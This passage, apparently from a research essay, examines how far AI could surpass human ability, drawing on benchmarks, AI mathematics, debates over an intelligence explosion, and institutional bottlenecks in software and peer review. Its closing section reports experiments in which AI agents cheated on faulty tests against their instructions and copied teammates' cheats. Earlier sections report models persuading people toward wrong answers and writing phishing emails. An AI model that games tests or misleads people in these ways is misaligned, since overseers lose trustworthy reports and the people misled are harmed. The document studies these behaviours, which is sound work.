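If the expert reaches a final score after 40 hours and the model passes that score after 20, the multiplier is 2. If the model's final score is lower than the expert's, the comparison uses the model's final score instead, and the multiplier is below 1.

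Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3 (margin of error 1.15 to 4.37), so it needed about 17 hours to get as far as the best expert did in 40. The next-best result that Jaffe and Sherburn discuss, 1.68 for Claude Fable 5.1, is compatible with no advantage. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost about a thirtieth as much as one by an expert.

The comparison puts a model at a disadvantage in one way, because it compares the average of the model's six attempts with the best human attempt. It favours the model in other ways. The experts had 4 to 16 hours of paid reading before they started and could not use AI to plan their experiments, while a laboratory's own researchers may have years of experience with a problem and colleagues to consult. There was also no limit on how long a model could think between experiments, because only processor time counted towards the 40 hours.

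Recent models have become much quicker at reaching a good result, but their final results are improving no faster than before. The best models' compute multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Their final scores, relative to the experts', have doubled about every 14.6 months throughout.

Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks with quick feedback and scores that a program can calculate. Models do worse on tasks without such scores. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well models could judge which of two proposals for AI safety research was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of 92 pairs. Guessing would give 50%, and other researchers would agree on an estimated 77%. The 60% figure may understate the model's judgement, because the model might have been right where it disagreed with the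 researchers. Nobody carried out the proposals to find out, and the same gap in the evidence makes peer review hard to improve.

### Cheap checking

Mathematics suits this kind of machine work because software can reject wrong answers. The October model made no progress on nine in ten problems, but these failures did little harm because each attempt cost at most about $1,000. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* includes a set of open problems chosen so that a program can check any proposed solution.

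If the same model proposed 4,000 medical treatments instead and 9% of them worked, doctors would need trials to find out which. The audit of trials at risk of bias implies a cost of roughly £700,000 to £8 million per trial, so testing all 4,000 would cost about £3 billion to £31 billion. By the estimates above, OpenAI's 4,000 attempts cost at most about $4 million. A machine with better judgement would propose fewer bad treatments, but it would have few trial results to learn from.

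Practical benefits may also come slowly from mathematics itself. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knew of no direct use for any of the October results. One of them speeds up the Fourier transform, a calculation central to signal processing, but only slightly. With the exponent he quotes, it would save less than a trillionth of the work even on an input with one number for every atom in the universe. He expects uses to follow once mathematicians understand the new ideas.

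### Solving and understanding

In September 2026, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, objected to the race to solve famous problems. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, they accepted that AI can solve major problems. But they argued that solving problems is only a proxy for understanding, which is what mathematicians want, and that AI companies harm the subject by treating famous problems as a benchmark.

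Solving a hard problem used to be a good proxy for new understanding, because nobody could solve one without understanding something new, which others could then learn from the proof. The AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis is correct but hasn't given people that understanding. TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) describes it as unreadable to humans. Other AI proofs are easier to learn from. For example, specialists have worked through and understood the proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which is about when quantum computers can beat ordinary ones.

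Even if the objection is right, these results show directly that there is room for improvement in solving problems. The objection applies a different standard, by which a proof that nobody can read achieves much less. An unreadable proof of the Riemann hypothesis would still be useful, because mathematicians have proved many theorems by assuming the hypothesis, and those theorems would no longer depend on an assumption. To do better by the medallists' standard, a machine would have to explain its proofs well enough for people to use the ideas elsewhere, and no program can yet check whether it has done so.

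## How the evidence is used to estimate the room above human ability

Machines have surpassed the best people at Go and at some kinds of mathematics, but those results don't show how much more machines could improve, or whether they will surpass people in other work. Several writers have tried to answer these questions using evidence about people. Their arguments each depend on all four steps of the inference from human faults to better machines.

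### Human faults and the growth of the brain

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky reasons roughly as follows:

1. People think poorly by the standards of a well-designed machine. Most cannot even multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads.
2. Our ancestors became far more intelligent without vastly bigger brains. Five million years of evolution made the brain only about four times larger.
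3. There is no known reason why improving a mind should suddenly get much harder just above the human level.
4. Better software could therefore take machines well beyond people, even on computers that their owners can already buy or rent.

The claim that people think poorly rests partly on laboratory experiments. Yudkowsky gives the example of a brain with 10¹⁴ processing elements failing Wason's card problem at the first attempt. This is weak evidence of room above human ability, because small groups of students usually solve the problem. He admits that no single study should convince anyone, and that his view is an impression from long acquaintance with the field. Larson's charge that psychologists misuse the rules of probability therefore weakens this evidence somewhat. It does not affect the multiplication example, where nobody disputes the right answer and machines clearly do not share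 the human weakness. But calculators have outperformed people at arithmetic for decades without outperforming them at much else.

The brain's evolution rules out the objection that each equal step in ability needs several times as much hardware as the last. It doesn't show what extra hardware alone would achieve, because the brain's organization changed too. Among people, brain size correlates with IQ at only about 0.3, and childhood nutrition may explain some of that correlation.

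In 2013, Yudkowsky had no measurements of progress beyond the human level. We now have one from Go, where programs kept improving rapidly after they passed the human champions. In forecasting, machines have only recently matched professionals, so nobody can yet tell whether progress slows at that level.

Yudkowsky also asked what happens when a machine uses its gains to improve itself again. He compared this with the first nuclear reactor, in Chicago in 1942, whose behaviour depended on how many new neutrons each neutron led to. Suppose that each improvement to a machine leads to another worth $k$ times as much. If $k$ is below 1, the total is

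$$1 + k + k^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-k}$$

times the first improvement, which is 2 for $k = 0.5$ and 10 for $k = 0.9$. If $k$ is 1 or more, improvement continues until $k$ falls or the machine runs out of room. The reactor's $k$ was 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. Human reasoning errors are evidence about the room, but they reveal almost nothing about $k$.

### Gains that come only once

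Yudkowsky gives the strongest argument against his own reading of human evolution. People outnumber chimpanzees, pass on what they learn, and grasp ideas such as algebra that chimpanzees cannot represent. The more of our success these advantages explain, the less of it can be credited to better brain design. If language and abstract thought are thresholds that a species crosses only once, the change from chimpanzees to people is also a poor guide to the gains from further improvement.

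He answers that people may have barely crossed the threshold for language. But crossing it could have brought most of the benefit. In his example, a thousand individuals who share 1% of their thinking might outdo 100 million who share nothing, while a thousand who share everything might still lose to 100 million who share 1%. He replies that if speech and writing had already brought most of the benefit, printing should have added little, yet the Industrial Revolution came after printing. Other things also changed in those centuries, so this is only suggestive.

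AI's recent results in mathematics are better evidence. Some of the October proofs combined published tools that no specialist had thought to put together. If a system gains that much from having read everyone's papers, people had not made full use of the knowledge they already shared.

The argument about abstraction starts from the fact that any general-purpose computer can run any program, given enough time and memory. By analogy, perhaps a human mind can already think anything thinkable. Yudkowsky answers that a person who cannot understand linear algebra could, with endless paper and patience, simulate John von Neumann's brain by hand and still not understand linear algebra. An immortal mouse could in principle do the same, so this kind of universality is far too easy to attain to show that a mind can understand everything.

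It is also possible that people can already understand every technology worth having. All the future technologies we can imagine seem to be within human understanding, but we could hardly imagine one whose basic ideas were beyond us.

The counter-case is correct that nobody can calculate the size of the next leap from the size of the last, but this doesn't show that there won't be one. As Yudkowsky says, each gain comes only once, since nobody can invent the steam engine twice, but new gains keep coming. He concedes that records of past growth can hardly settle the question.

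### Limits to prediction

Neil Lawrence, a machine-learning researcher, argued that uncertainty builds up as one looks further ahead, until more computing power no longer helps. That would limit how intelligent anything could usefully be. Sotala accepts that such limits exist but sees no reason to think that people are near them. The biological limits on the brain, such as the size of the birth canal, have nothing to do with how predictable the world is, so it would be a coincidence if extra intelligence stopped being useful right at the human level.

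This works as a reply to Lawrence, but it leaves open whether the limit is slightly above the best people or far above them. Sotala therefore adds evidence that greater ability continues to help at the top of the human range. A long-term American study followed people who had scored in the top 1% as children. Of those in the lowest quarter of that 1%, 3.8% later earned a patent, compared with 7.5% of those in the highest quarter. In a group selected for ability at the one-in-10,000 level, 19% did. There is no sign that ability stops mattering, although the children with the highest scores may also have had better schools and more encouragement, which could explain part of the difference.

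Sotala also proposes that machines could do better than people by including thousands of causes and steps in their simulations. Gary Klein, the psychologist who studied firefighters, found that people's mental simulations usually involve about three causes and six steps, apparently because working memory can't hold more. But in the study that tried to predict children's lives, using thousands of variables barely improved on a formula with four. Extra variables help only if they carry information and there are enough cases to learn from.

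One of Klein's examples shows the same thing. A professor predicted how Poland's economy would respond to market reform by thinking through inflation, unemployment and exchange rates. He did well, except that unemployment rose more slowly than he had expected, probably because the government closed factories less ruthlessly than it had promised. A larger simulation would have made the same mistake unless it included evidence that ministers would hesitate.

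Sotala's best point may be that a machine doesn't need to see far ahead, because better judgement at each step can change the outcome even when nobody could have predicted it. A chess master cannot plan a whole game from the first move, but still beats a novice by responding better to each new position.

### Counting orders of magnitude

Davidson and Houlden, in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), tried to put a number on the room for improvement. Forethought is a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI. Its unit is *effective compute*:

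$$\text{effective compute} = \text{computing power} \times \text{efficiency of the software}$$

If a new method gets the same result with a tenth of the computation, effective compute rises by one order of magnitude without any added hardware.

The estimate starts from how much computing a person uses to learn. At 10¹⁵ operations a second, the brain would perform about 10²⁴ operations in thirty years, or about 10⁹ seconds. Davidson and Houlden suppose that the first AI able to do all of an AI company's research takes 10²⁸ operations to train. Human learning would then be 10⁴ times as efficient as that AI's training, so software could improve by at least four orders of magnitude. They allow for two to six. An earlier note, Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), assumes a training run of 10²⁹ operations and gets five.

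Davidson and Houlden then ask how far human learning itself falls short of the best possible. They guess a range for each of seven improvements:

| What could improve on human learning | Guessed gain | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| More data for a brain of this size | 10 to 100,000 times | 1 to 5 |
| More of the data relevant to the job | 3 to 10 times | 0.5 to 1 |
| Better teaching material | 3 to 300 times | 0.5 to 2.5 |
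| Freedom from the brain's physical layout | 3 to 100 times | 0.5 to 2 |
| The best features of different people combined | 3 to 10 times | 0.5 to 1 |
| A better learning method than evolution found | 3 to 30 times | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| Faster communication than speech | 3 to 10 times | 0.5 to 1 |

Multiplied together, these come to 4 to 14 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden lowered the top figure to 10 in case they had counted some gains twice. Adding the gap between machines and people gives a total of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so the total is equivalent to 6 to 16 years of progress at that rate.

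The human shortfalls in this list are short lives, time spent on unrelated things, mediocre teaching, slow speech and the gap between ordinary people and the most able. The list leaves out reasoning errors and unreliable research, so the estimate does not depend on whether bias experiments replicate. Forethought acknowledges that the estimate is mostly guesswork. The surveys and interviews with AI researchers in the same paper cover a different question, which is how much automated research would speed up progress.

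The largest item is especially sensitive to how data is counted. Experiments on language models suggest that a network learns most efficiently from about 20 pieces of data per adjustable connection. The brain has about 10¹⁴ connections, so at that ratio it would need 2 × 10¹⁵ pieces. Forethought counts one piece per second, or 10⁹ in 30 years, which is about two million times too few. But Cannell estimates that the senses take in about 10¹⁵ bits over a lifetime. If 10 bits make one piece of data, the brain is short by a factor of only 20, which removes most of this item from the estimate.

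Adding up the lowest guesses and then the highest also exaggerates the uncertainty, because it assumes that every guess is wrong in the same direction. If the seven guesses were independent and equally likely to fall anywhere in their ranges (in orders of magnitude), the total would have a 90% chance of being between about 6.5 and 11. But the same two people made all the guesses, and someone who is too optimistic about one is probably too optimistic about others.

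Another objection is that small children already learn very efficiently. Suppose that learning how objects and people behave takes the equivalent of one full year, and that evolution has made that year as efficient as possible. Even perfect teaching could then shorten 30 years of learning to one year at best, a gain of about 1.5 orders of magnitude. The guesses about the amount, relevance and quality of data add up to more than that, between 2 and 8.5 orders of magnitude.

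This overstates the objection, because Forethought is estimating how much more capable a machine could become with the same amount of computing, not how little computing it would need to match a person. Engineers can also copy the results of early learning from one machine to the next. And evolution has had almost no time to adapt people to scientific research.

Forethought uses an estimate by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt to suggest that six orders of magnitude more effective compute might provide 1,000 times as many AI researchers, each thinking four times as fast. They would be ahead of the top human expert by about three times the gap between that expert and a median one. This is another guess, but it illustrates why a millionfold increase in effective compute should not be taken to mean a millionfold increase in ability.

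Better chips and more of them would add to the total whether or not human thinking has any faults. Forethought estimates that chips could become about six orders of magnitude more efficient before reaching Landauer's limit. Using far more of the Earth's sunlight to run them could add about five more orders of magnitude of computing power.

### People with tools

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute reaches nearly the opposite conclusion:

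1. Human ability includes the tools people use, and AI is one of those tools.
2. People's main weakness is speed, which is why machines win so easily at chess.
3. Few important tasks depend on superhuman speed. Where one does, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, people build a narrow tool for the fast part and keep control of the rest.
4. Many other tasks have a high irreducible error, and people are already close to it.
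5. AI will therefore far outperform people at relatively few real tasks.

The estimated room above human ability depends on whether AI counts as a human tool. If the best human performer is a person with the best AI, no machine can far exceed human ability, but only because the machine's ability already counts as human. The interesting question is whether the person adds anything to what the AI can do alone. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that a chess player working with a program can hardly do better than play the program's moves. In the test on difficult medical cases, doctors with a language model did worse than the model alone. But in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematician guided the models for months.

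Speed does not fully explain the machines' advantage either. Official hurricane forecasters could consult Google DeepMind's model in 2026, but by early September its predictions of storm paths were still better than theirs. One Go teacher thought that KataGo's advantage over the world's top player came from its judgement of positions, not its calculation.

The claim about irreducible error is the most serious one. The AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, accepts in its reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, that such error exists. But like Sotala, it sees no reason to place the limit at the human level. It points out that there is no single human level. The best performer in a city will usually beat the best in a village, and someone with better tools will beat both. Someone looking for the limit of forecasting would have chosen professional pundits in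 1980, individual superforecasters in 2010, and teams of superforecasters in 2020.

That history is a good reason to distrust claims that the limit has been reached, but it doesn't show that much room remains. The best of a million people will usually beat the best of a hundred even if both are just below a hard limit. The advances in forecasting also came from people with better methods and tools, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. The AI Futures Project concedes that forecasting may not have much room left.

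### Persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interest. They stress self-interest because participants in many persuasion tests give up very little. In one test, people only had to say whether they believed a claim, and in another they could donate a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do anyway.

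Some studies from 2025 come closer to what they had in mind. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues paid people for correct answers in a quiz while either another person or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to influence them by text chat. The human persuaders could earn a bonus for succeeding but had no special training. When persuaders argued for a wrong answer, the model succeeded about 46% of the time and people about 35%. The quiz-takers who were misled lost only a little money, and they thought they were choosing the right answer.

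Phishing, which means tricking someone into opening a harmful link, is a task on which AI has been compared with specialists. For *AI-Powered Phishing Outperforms Elite Red Teams in 2025*, the security company Hoxhunt (2025) sent people simulated attacks written either by its own experts or by AI. In 2023 the AI's emails were 31% less effective than the experts'. By March 2025 they were 24% more effective, a difference of only about half a percentage point because fewer than 3% of people fell for either kind. Hoxhunt sells training against such attacks, so it benefits if people fear them.

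In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Additional training made some models up to 51% more persuasive, so those models had not already reached a ceiling. But the study measured changes in political opinion, which are very different from decisions to hand over one's savings.

The prediction therefore already looks doubtful for small deceptions. These experiments did not test requests for the large sacrifices that would matter most, such as asking an employee to betray a company. Most people may refuse such requests no matter who asks, and a better argument may not change that.

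### Diminishing returns

The philosopher Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, questions whether machines could improve themselves fast enough and for long enough to leave people far behind. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easy fish are caught first and the rest take longer to catch, no matter who is fishing. For example, American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs for every billion dollars of research in the 1950s, and less than one in the 2000s. A single bottleneck can also slow the whole process. If nine tenths of a calculation becomes instantaneous and the last tenth takes as long as before, the whole calculation is only ten times faster.

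He adds that exponential growth in computing has brought at best linear gains in performance. Chips had 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but few people would say computers had become 33 million times as intelligent. In chess and Go, ratings rose by roughly the same amount each time computing power multiplied.

However, whether such gains are linear depends on the scale used to measure them. Each 400-point gain in Elo rating multiplies the odds of winning by ten (counting draws as half a win), so if a program gains a steady 40 points a year, its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially, by a factor of ten every decade. Thorstad could fairly reply that gains should be judged by their effect on the world, which no rating measures.

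Forethought agrees that ideas get harder to find, and tries to measure whether more researchers can make up for it. It defines $r$ as the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. Once AI does the research, better software also means more research effort. If $r$ is above 1, the added effort more than makes up for the growing difficulty, and progress speeds up. In computer vision, $r$ was about 1.4. Davidson and Houlden raised this figure to include gains it had left out, then lowered it because computing power would be fixed and the easiest ideas would already have been found. Their final estimate is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, and they think there is about a 40% chance that progress would slow down instead.

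In their model, $r$ also falls steadily to zero as software approaches its limit. If $r$ starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after software has covered a sixth of the distance. Progress therefore accelerates for the first order of magnitude if the limit is 6 orders away, and for the first 2.7 orders if it is 16 away. This means the uncertain guesses about human learning affect estimates of how capable machines eventually become more than estimates of how long their progress accelerates.

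Thorstad's objections are strongest against the fastest scenarios. Someone could accept all of them and still expect machines to surpass people by a wide margin, just more slowly, because many ideas may remain to be found even if each takes longer to find.

### Intelligence and its surroundings

The AI researcher François Chollet argued in a 2017 essay that an intelligence explosion is impossible. He began with the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. He concluded that there is no such thing as general intelligence, only intelligence specialized for particular problems. He argued that a human brain is specialized for being human and might not survive long in an octopus's body, and that it also depends on upbringing and culture. Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* quotes Chollet's summary that the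 bottleneck is "our environment, not our brain".

The theorem is true but has little bearing on the real world. MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), which Yudkowsky wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explains why with coin tosses. If every sequence of heads and tails were equally likely, a thousand heads in a row would be no reason to expect another. In a world with regularities, a simple rule does much better. After $M$ heads and $N$ tails, it gives

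$$P(\text{next toss is heads}) = \frac{M+1}{M+N+2}$$

so after four heads and no tails the chance of tails is 1 in 6. The rule can learn any fixed bias, but for the repeating sequence heads, tails, tails it only settles on a one-third chance of heads. A person soon notices the pattern and predicts every toss. The person's method is more general in the sense that matters, and nothing in the theorem prevents a machine from having a more general one still.

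Chollet's point about surroundings is harder to dismiss. It is a good description of medicine and politics, where information is scarce, but a poor one of mathematics. A machine that predicts which patients will recover depends on what hospitals have recorded, and thinking cannot supply the result of a test that nobody took. MIRI answers that AlphaGo Zero surpassed the whole human tradition of Go without human teachers or recorded games, but the rules of Go contain everything a player needs to know.

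Critics of the whole debate also object to placing minds on a single scale. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that an outstanding AI system may fail at tasks that seem obvious to people, and that a high score on one kind of test is weak evidence about other abilities. The AI Futures Project replies that size also has many dimensions, yet a jumbo jet is clearly larger than a person. That reply is fair for very large differences, but for smaller ones it makes sense to estimate the room above human ability separately for each task.

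More recently, Chollet has described intelligence as a conversion ratio with an upper bound. Towell's *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar* reports that he compares improving it to making a ball rounder, which eventually brings only marginal gains. This reasonably describes any skill with a best possible result, but it doesn't show how close people already are to that limit. A long plateau, like the one in professional Go before AlphaGo, can make them seem closer than they are.

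## Whether the faults of institutions would speed machines up or hold them back

A new drug typically takes more than ten years to get from the laboratory to the pharmacy. People can cite this delay as evidence for opposite predictions about machines, depending on what they think causes it. Those who blame grant applications, duplicated experiments and unpublished failures will expect machines to go much faster, because machines can read every earlier result and don't need careers. Those who blame clinical trials, regulators and scarce equipment will expect machines to face the same delays.

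Some faults also waste results without causing delay. By Glasziou and Chalmers's figures, only 12.5 of every 100 health research projects are usable. Machines that avoided every fault Glasziou and Chalmers counted would get eight times as many usable studies from the same patients, but no trial would end sooner. The machines' owners would also need to publish failures, and OpenAI has mostly not published those of its mathematical model.

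### Partial speed-up

Suppose that thinking takes a share $f$ of a project's time and becomes $s$ times faster, while everything else takes as long as before. Then

$$\text{speed-up of the whole project} = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

Suppose a project takes 100 weeks, 60 of them spent thinking and 40 waiting for experiments, deliveries and approvals. If thinking became 100 times faster, it would take 0.6 weeks and the whole project would take 40.6. The project would be only about 2.5 times faster, and even instant thinking would hardly improve on that. The table shows what happens if the waiting gets shorter too.

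| Thinking becomes | Waiting unchanged | Waiting halved | Waiting cut to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| No faster | 1 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 10 times faster | 2.2 | 3.8 | 10 |
| 100 times faster | 2.5 | 4.9 | 22 |

Once thinking is ten times faster, making it ten times faster again saves about five weeks, while halving the wait saves 20 weeks. The 60% share for thinking is an assumption, and the actual share varies by field. In pure mathematics, thinking takes up nearly all the time, which is one reason machines could progress so fast there.

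### Returns to intelligence

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, asks what limits progress once intelligence is plentiful. He imagines millions of copies of a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He thinks we should ask how much extra intelligence adds to each task, since it may add little when something else is scarce, just as more pilots add little to an air force that has run out of planes.

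He lists five things that could limit what superior intelligence achieves. Cells, animals and people react at their own speed. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where theorists have plenty of ideas but too few measurements to choose between them. Some systems are chaotic, laws and customs rule out some actions, and physics rules out others. He therefore rejects the idea that superior intelligence would transform the world in days, but he also rejects the idea that it would add very little.

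He thinks the returns are high in biology. He estimates that the field produces about one major discovery a year, such as CRISPR gene editing or a new kind of microscope, and that these discoveries arguably account for more than half of its progress. He believes many more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. His evidence is that a few people make most of them, often more than once, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many also came years later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a general editing tool, and the inventor of mRNA vaccines struggled for years to get support.

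Amodei uses the faults of institutions as evidence that better thinkers would make discoveries faster, but his examples only partly support him. Biologists noticed the CRISPR sequences in the 1980s, but no experiment confirmed until 2007 that they protect bacteria from viruses, so necessary laboratory work accounts for some of the 25-year delay. A scientist who makes one great discovery also gets more money and better colleagues, which makes a second one more likely. A machine with an idea as unfashionable as mRNA vaccines once were would still need someone to fund the experiments.

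### Redesigning the slow steps

Amodei replies that smarter agents can shorten the wait. They might find a cell test that replaces an animal test, build instruments that collect the missing data, or design better trials. The AI Futures Project also suggests that superintelligent systems could influence bureaucracies to cut red tape. But trials produce information, so a regulator who waived one would get a drug to patients sooner without knowing whether it worked.

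History offers some support to both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor write in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that electricity barely affected productivity figures for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station. Factories gained much from it only after their owners changed how they laid out buildings, organized work, and hired and trained people. So people did redesign the slow steps, but it took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread at a similar pace.

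The AI Futures Project replies that the boldest users set the pace, not the most cautious. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals to adopt it. But such use can be shallow. By Narayanan and Kapoor's figures, 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. And although a doctor can start using a chatbot without anyone's permission, a new drug still needs approval.

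Forethought argues that machines can no longer improve by copying human experts once they surpass them, and will have to produce better training data from scratch. It expects this to slow AI research, but says progress would still accelerate because the slowdown is about the same at every step.

A delay proportional to the work would not change the rate at which improvements speed up, but a delay of fixed length would limit how fast they could come. Suppose that successive improvements would take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months. If each takes 50% longer, they take 18, 9, 4.5 and 2.25 months, and each step still takes half as long as the one before. If a six-month trial is added to each instead, they take 18, 12, 9 and 7.5 months, and no later step can take less than six months.

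AI companies can test most of their ideas on their own computers, and few regulations slow them down. They have to wait for chips and long training runs, but they can try many ideas on small models first. Institutional delays should therefore hold back AI research less than medicine. A company could have machines that design drugs far better than people do, years before many of those drugs reach patients.

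### Writing software and releasing it

Programmers have used AI heavily for long enough to show what happens when one step gets much faster. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share their work. It compared developers who adopted AI tools with developers who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. The table gives the estimated effect of adopting every generation of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone.

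| Measure of output | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Saved sets of changes ("commits") | 2.8 |
| Proposed changes sent for review ("pull requests") | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180% but releases by only 30%. The formula for partial speed-up would give this result if writing lines of code had been about a quarter of the work. The comparison is rough because AI may use more lines to do the same job.

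Demirer and colleagues express the pattern as an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor substitute for the human effort that comes after it. If code and later human effort start with equal weight, and AI multiplies the code by $s$ while the effort stays the same, this elasticity gives

$$\text{output} = \left(\frac{s^{-3} + 1}{2}\right)^{-1/3}$$

Doubling the code then raises output by 21%, and an unlimited supply of code raises it by only 26%.

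Usage grew even less than releases. The number of new apps rose in most of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues checked, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them. Either the extra apps were poor or people had no time to discover them. The study does not cover software that companies build for themselves, where AI may have helped more. Eastwood also notes in *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) that agents working alone could not release software directly, so the 30% excludes any effect they had on releases.

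A company can speed up the later steps by automating them too. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software firm whose technology chief told them in June 2025 to double their output with AI. Ten months later, they were merging twice as many pull requests per person, and each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. Automated review soon covered more of the changes than human review did, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment.

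The share of changes that the firm later reversed did not rise. Much of the human review may have been unnecessary, or the harm may take longer to appear. The firm was unusually well suited to using AI, but even its gains were concentrated in newer projects and barely visible in old ones.

Some individual projects have gone much faster. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes translating the 535,496 lines of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, into the programming language Rust. Up to 64 copies of Anthropic's Claude worked at once under Sumner's supervision and finished in 11 days, for about $165,000. Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed a year. He works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, but anyone can inspect the code.

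The work suited machines because the old program defined what the new one should do. Bun already had a set of tests, with more than a million checks, that did not depend on the programming language. Even so, the rewrite introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed, and the new version was still a preview eight weeks after the translation was finished. Compared with a year, eleven days is a 33-fold speedup, but the 66 days from the start of the work to Sumner's account of it are only about a 5.5-fold speedup, and the final release had yet to come.

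GitHub's engineers took about nine times as long to produce a similar amount of code in the same language when they rebuilt the software behind their Copilot assistant. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that they worked for 14.5 weeks, split the work into 128 pull requests with human review, and kept releasing new versions throughout. Human checking probably accounts for some of the extra time, though the projects also differ in other ways.

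### More papers and too few reviewers

Scientific publishing has the same bottleneck, and AI has made it worse. CHI, a leading conference on how people use computers, received 3,182 papers in 2023 and 6,730 in 2026, according to *What happens when reviewers receive AI feedback in their reviews?* (2026). Its organizers complained of a "collapse in reviewer recruitment", as *Reporting and Reviewing LLM-Integrated Systems in HCI* (2026) reports. AI is probably not the only cause of the increase, since submissions were already growing before it could write papers.

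In autumn 2026 arXiv, the largest website for papers not yet reviewed, limited how many each person may submit. The limit is two a month, according to *Publishing a paper a week is a bad thing, actually* (Cutts, 2026). *How can research platforms deal with the ‘slop’ deluge?* (Jones, 2026) links the debate over the limit to AI's effect on low-quality output. A machine that could write a sound paper every day would face the same limit.

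Journals have been slower to respond. Munger (2026), in *Editors Should Reject Bad AI-Written Academic Articles Because They’re Bad*, describes being asked to review three papers in two months that he judged to be largely AI-written. None included the full disclosure of AI use that the journals required, and the editors told him they would not act on it. If universities reward people for the number of papers they publish, that fault does more harm when AI makes papers easier to write.

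Reviewers are also using AI, with or without permission. *Local AI pre-screening for human triple-blind peer review in health sciences* (2026) cites an estimate that AI wrote 21% of the 75,800 reviews for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. Another conference, ICML, used watermarked files to detect whether reviewers who had agreed not to use language models were using them anyway. It found violations in about 1% of all reviews and rejected 497 papers as a result, according to *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026).

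Other organizers have used AI reviewers openly. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reports that the AAAI conference gave each of its 22,977 main submissions an AI review alongside the human ones. In surveys, authors and committee members found the AI reviews useful and preferred them to human reviews on some points, including technical accuracy. This suggests machines could relieve the shortage of reviewers. But the surveys measured opinions, and nobody yet knows whether the AI reviews pick out better research.

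### Faults that machines share with people

Machines are completely free of some human faults, such as fatigue, but they seem to have learned others from human writing. Language models tend to agree with whoever is asking, and like people they reason better with counts than with percentages. *Local AI pre-screening* cites a comparison of 11,000 AI reviews of 1,000 papers, in which the models' ratings varied less than human reviewers' but were more favourable and too confident.

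The models had less noise but more bias. That would be worse overall if every journal used the same model, because extra reviews would not cancel the bias.

Some of these faults are easy to reduce in machines. Sumner found that Claude, like a human programmer, tended to favour its own code, so he had at least two other copies review each change. The copies could not see the reasoning behind the change and were told to look for reasons it was wrong. A human team could do the same, but few could afford to pay two people to look for errors in every line.

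### Cheating that spreads between agents

Machines working together can also develop the faults of an institution. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents, most of them copies of one OpenAI model. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would fail. The instructions forbade tricks such as writing the test's expected answer directly into the code. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail the test, or stop and report the fault.

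In the team experiments, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code, usually labeled to show whether the system had accepted it.

| Situation | Share of agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| The record showed only honest work | 4% |
| The record showed an accepted cheat | 94% |
| An AI reviewer had judged the cheat, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

Even in the first round, when the record was still empty and gave them no example to copy, 33% of team members cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence telling them that the system accepted any code that passed the visible tests. Thirty of 68 agents working alone cheated when given that sentence, but only 4 of 68 team members cheated without it.

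Rejecting a cheat did not undo its effect. The AI reviewer approved one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated anyway. When agents saw a note that an audit had reversed an acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. Vaid offers two explanations. An accepted cheat may work as permission, which would explain why the label matters so much. A cheat also shows a method that passes, which would explain why agents copy rejected cheats too.

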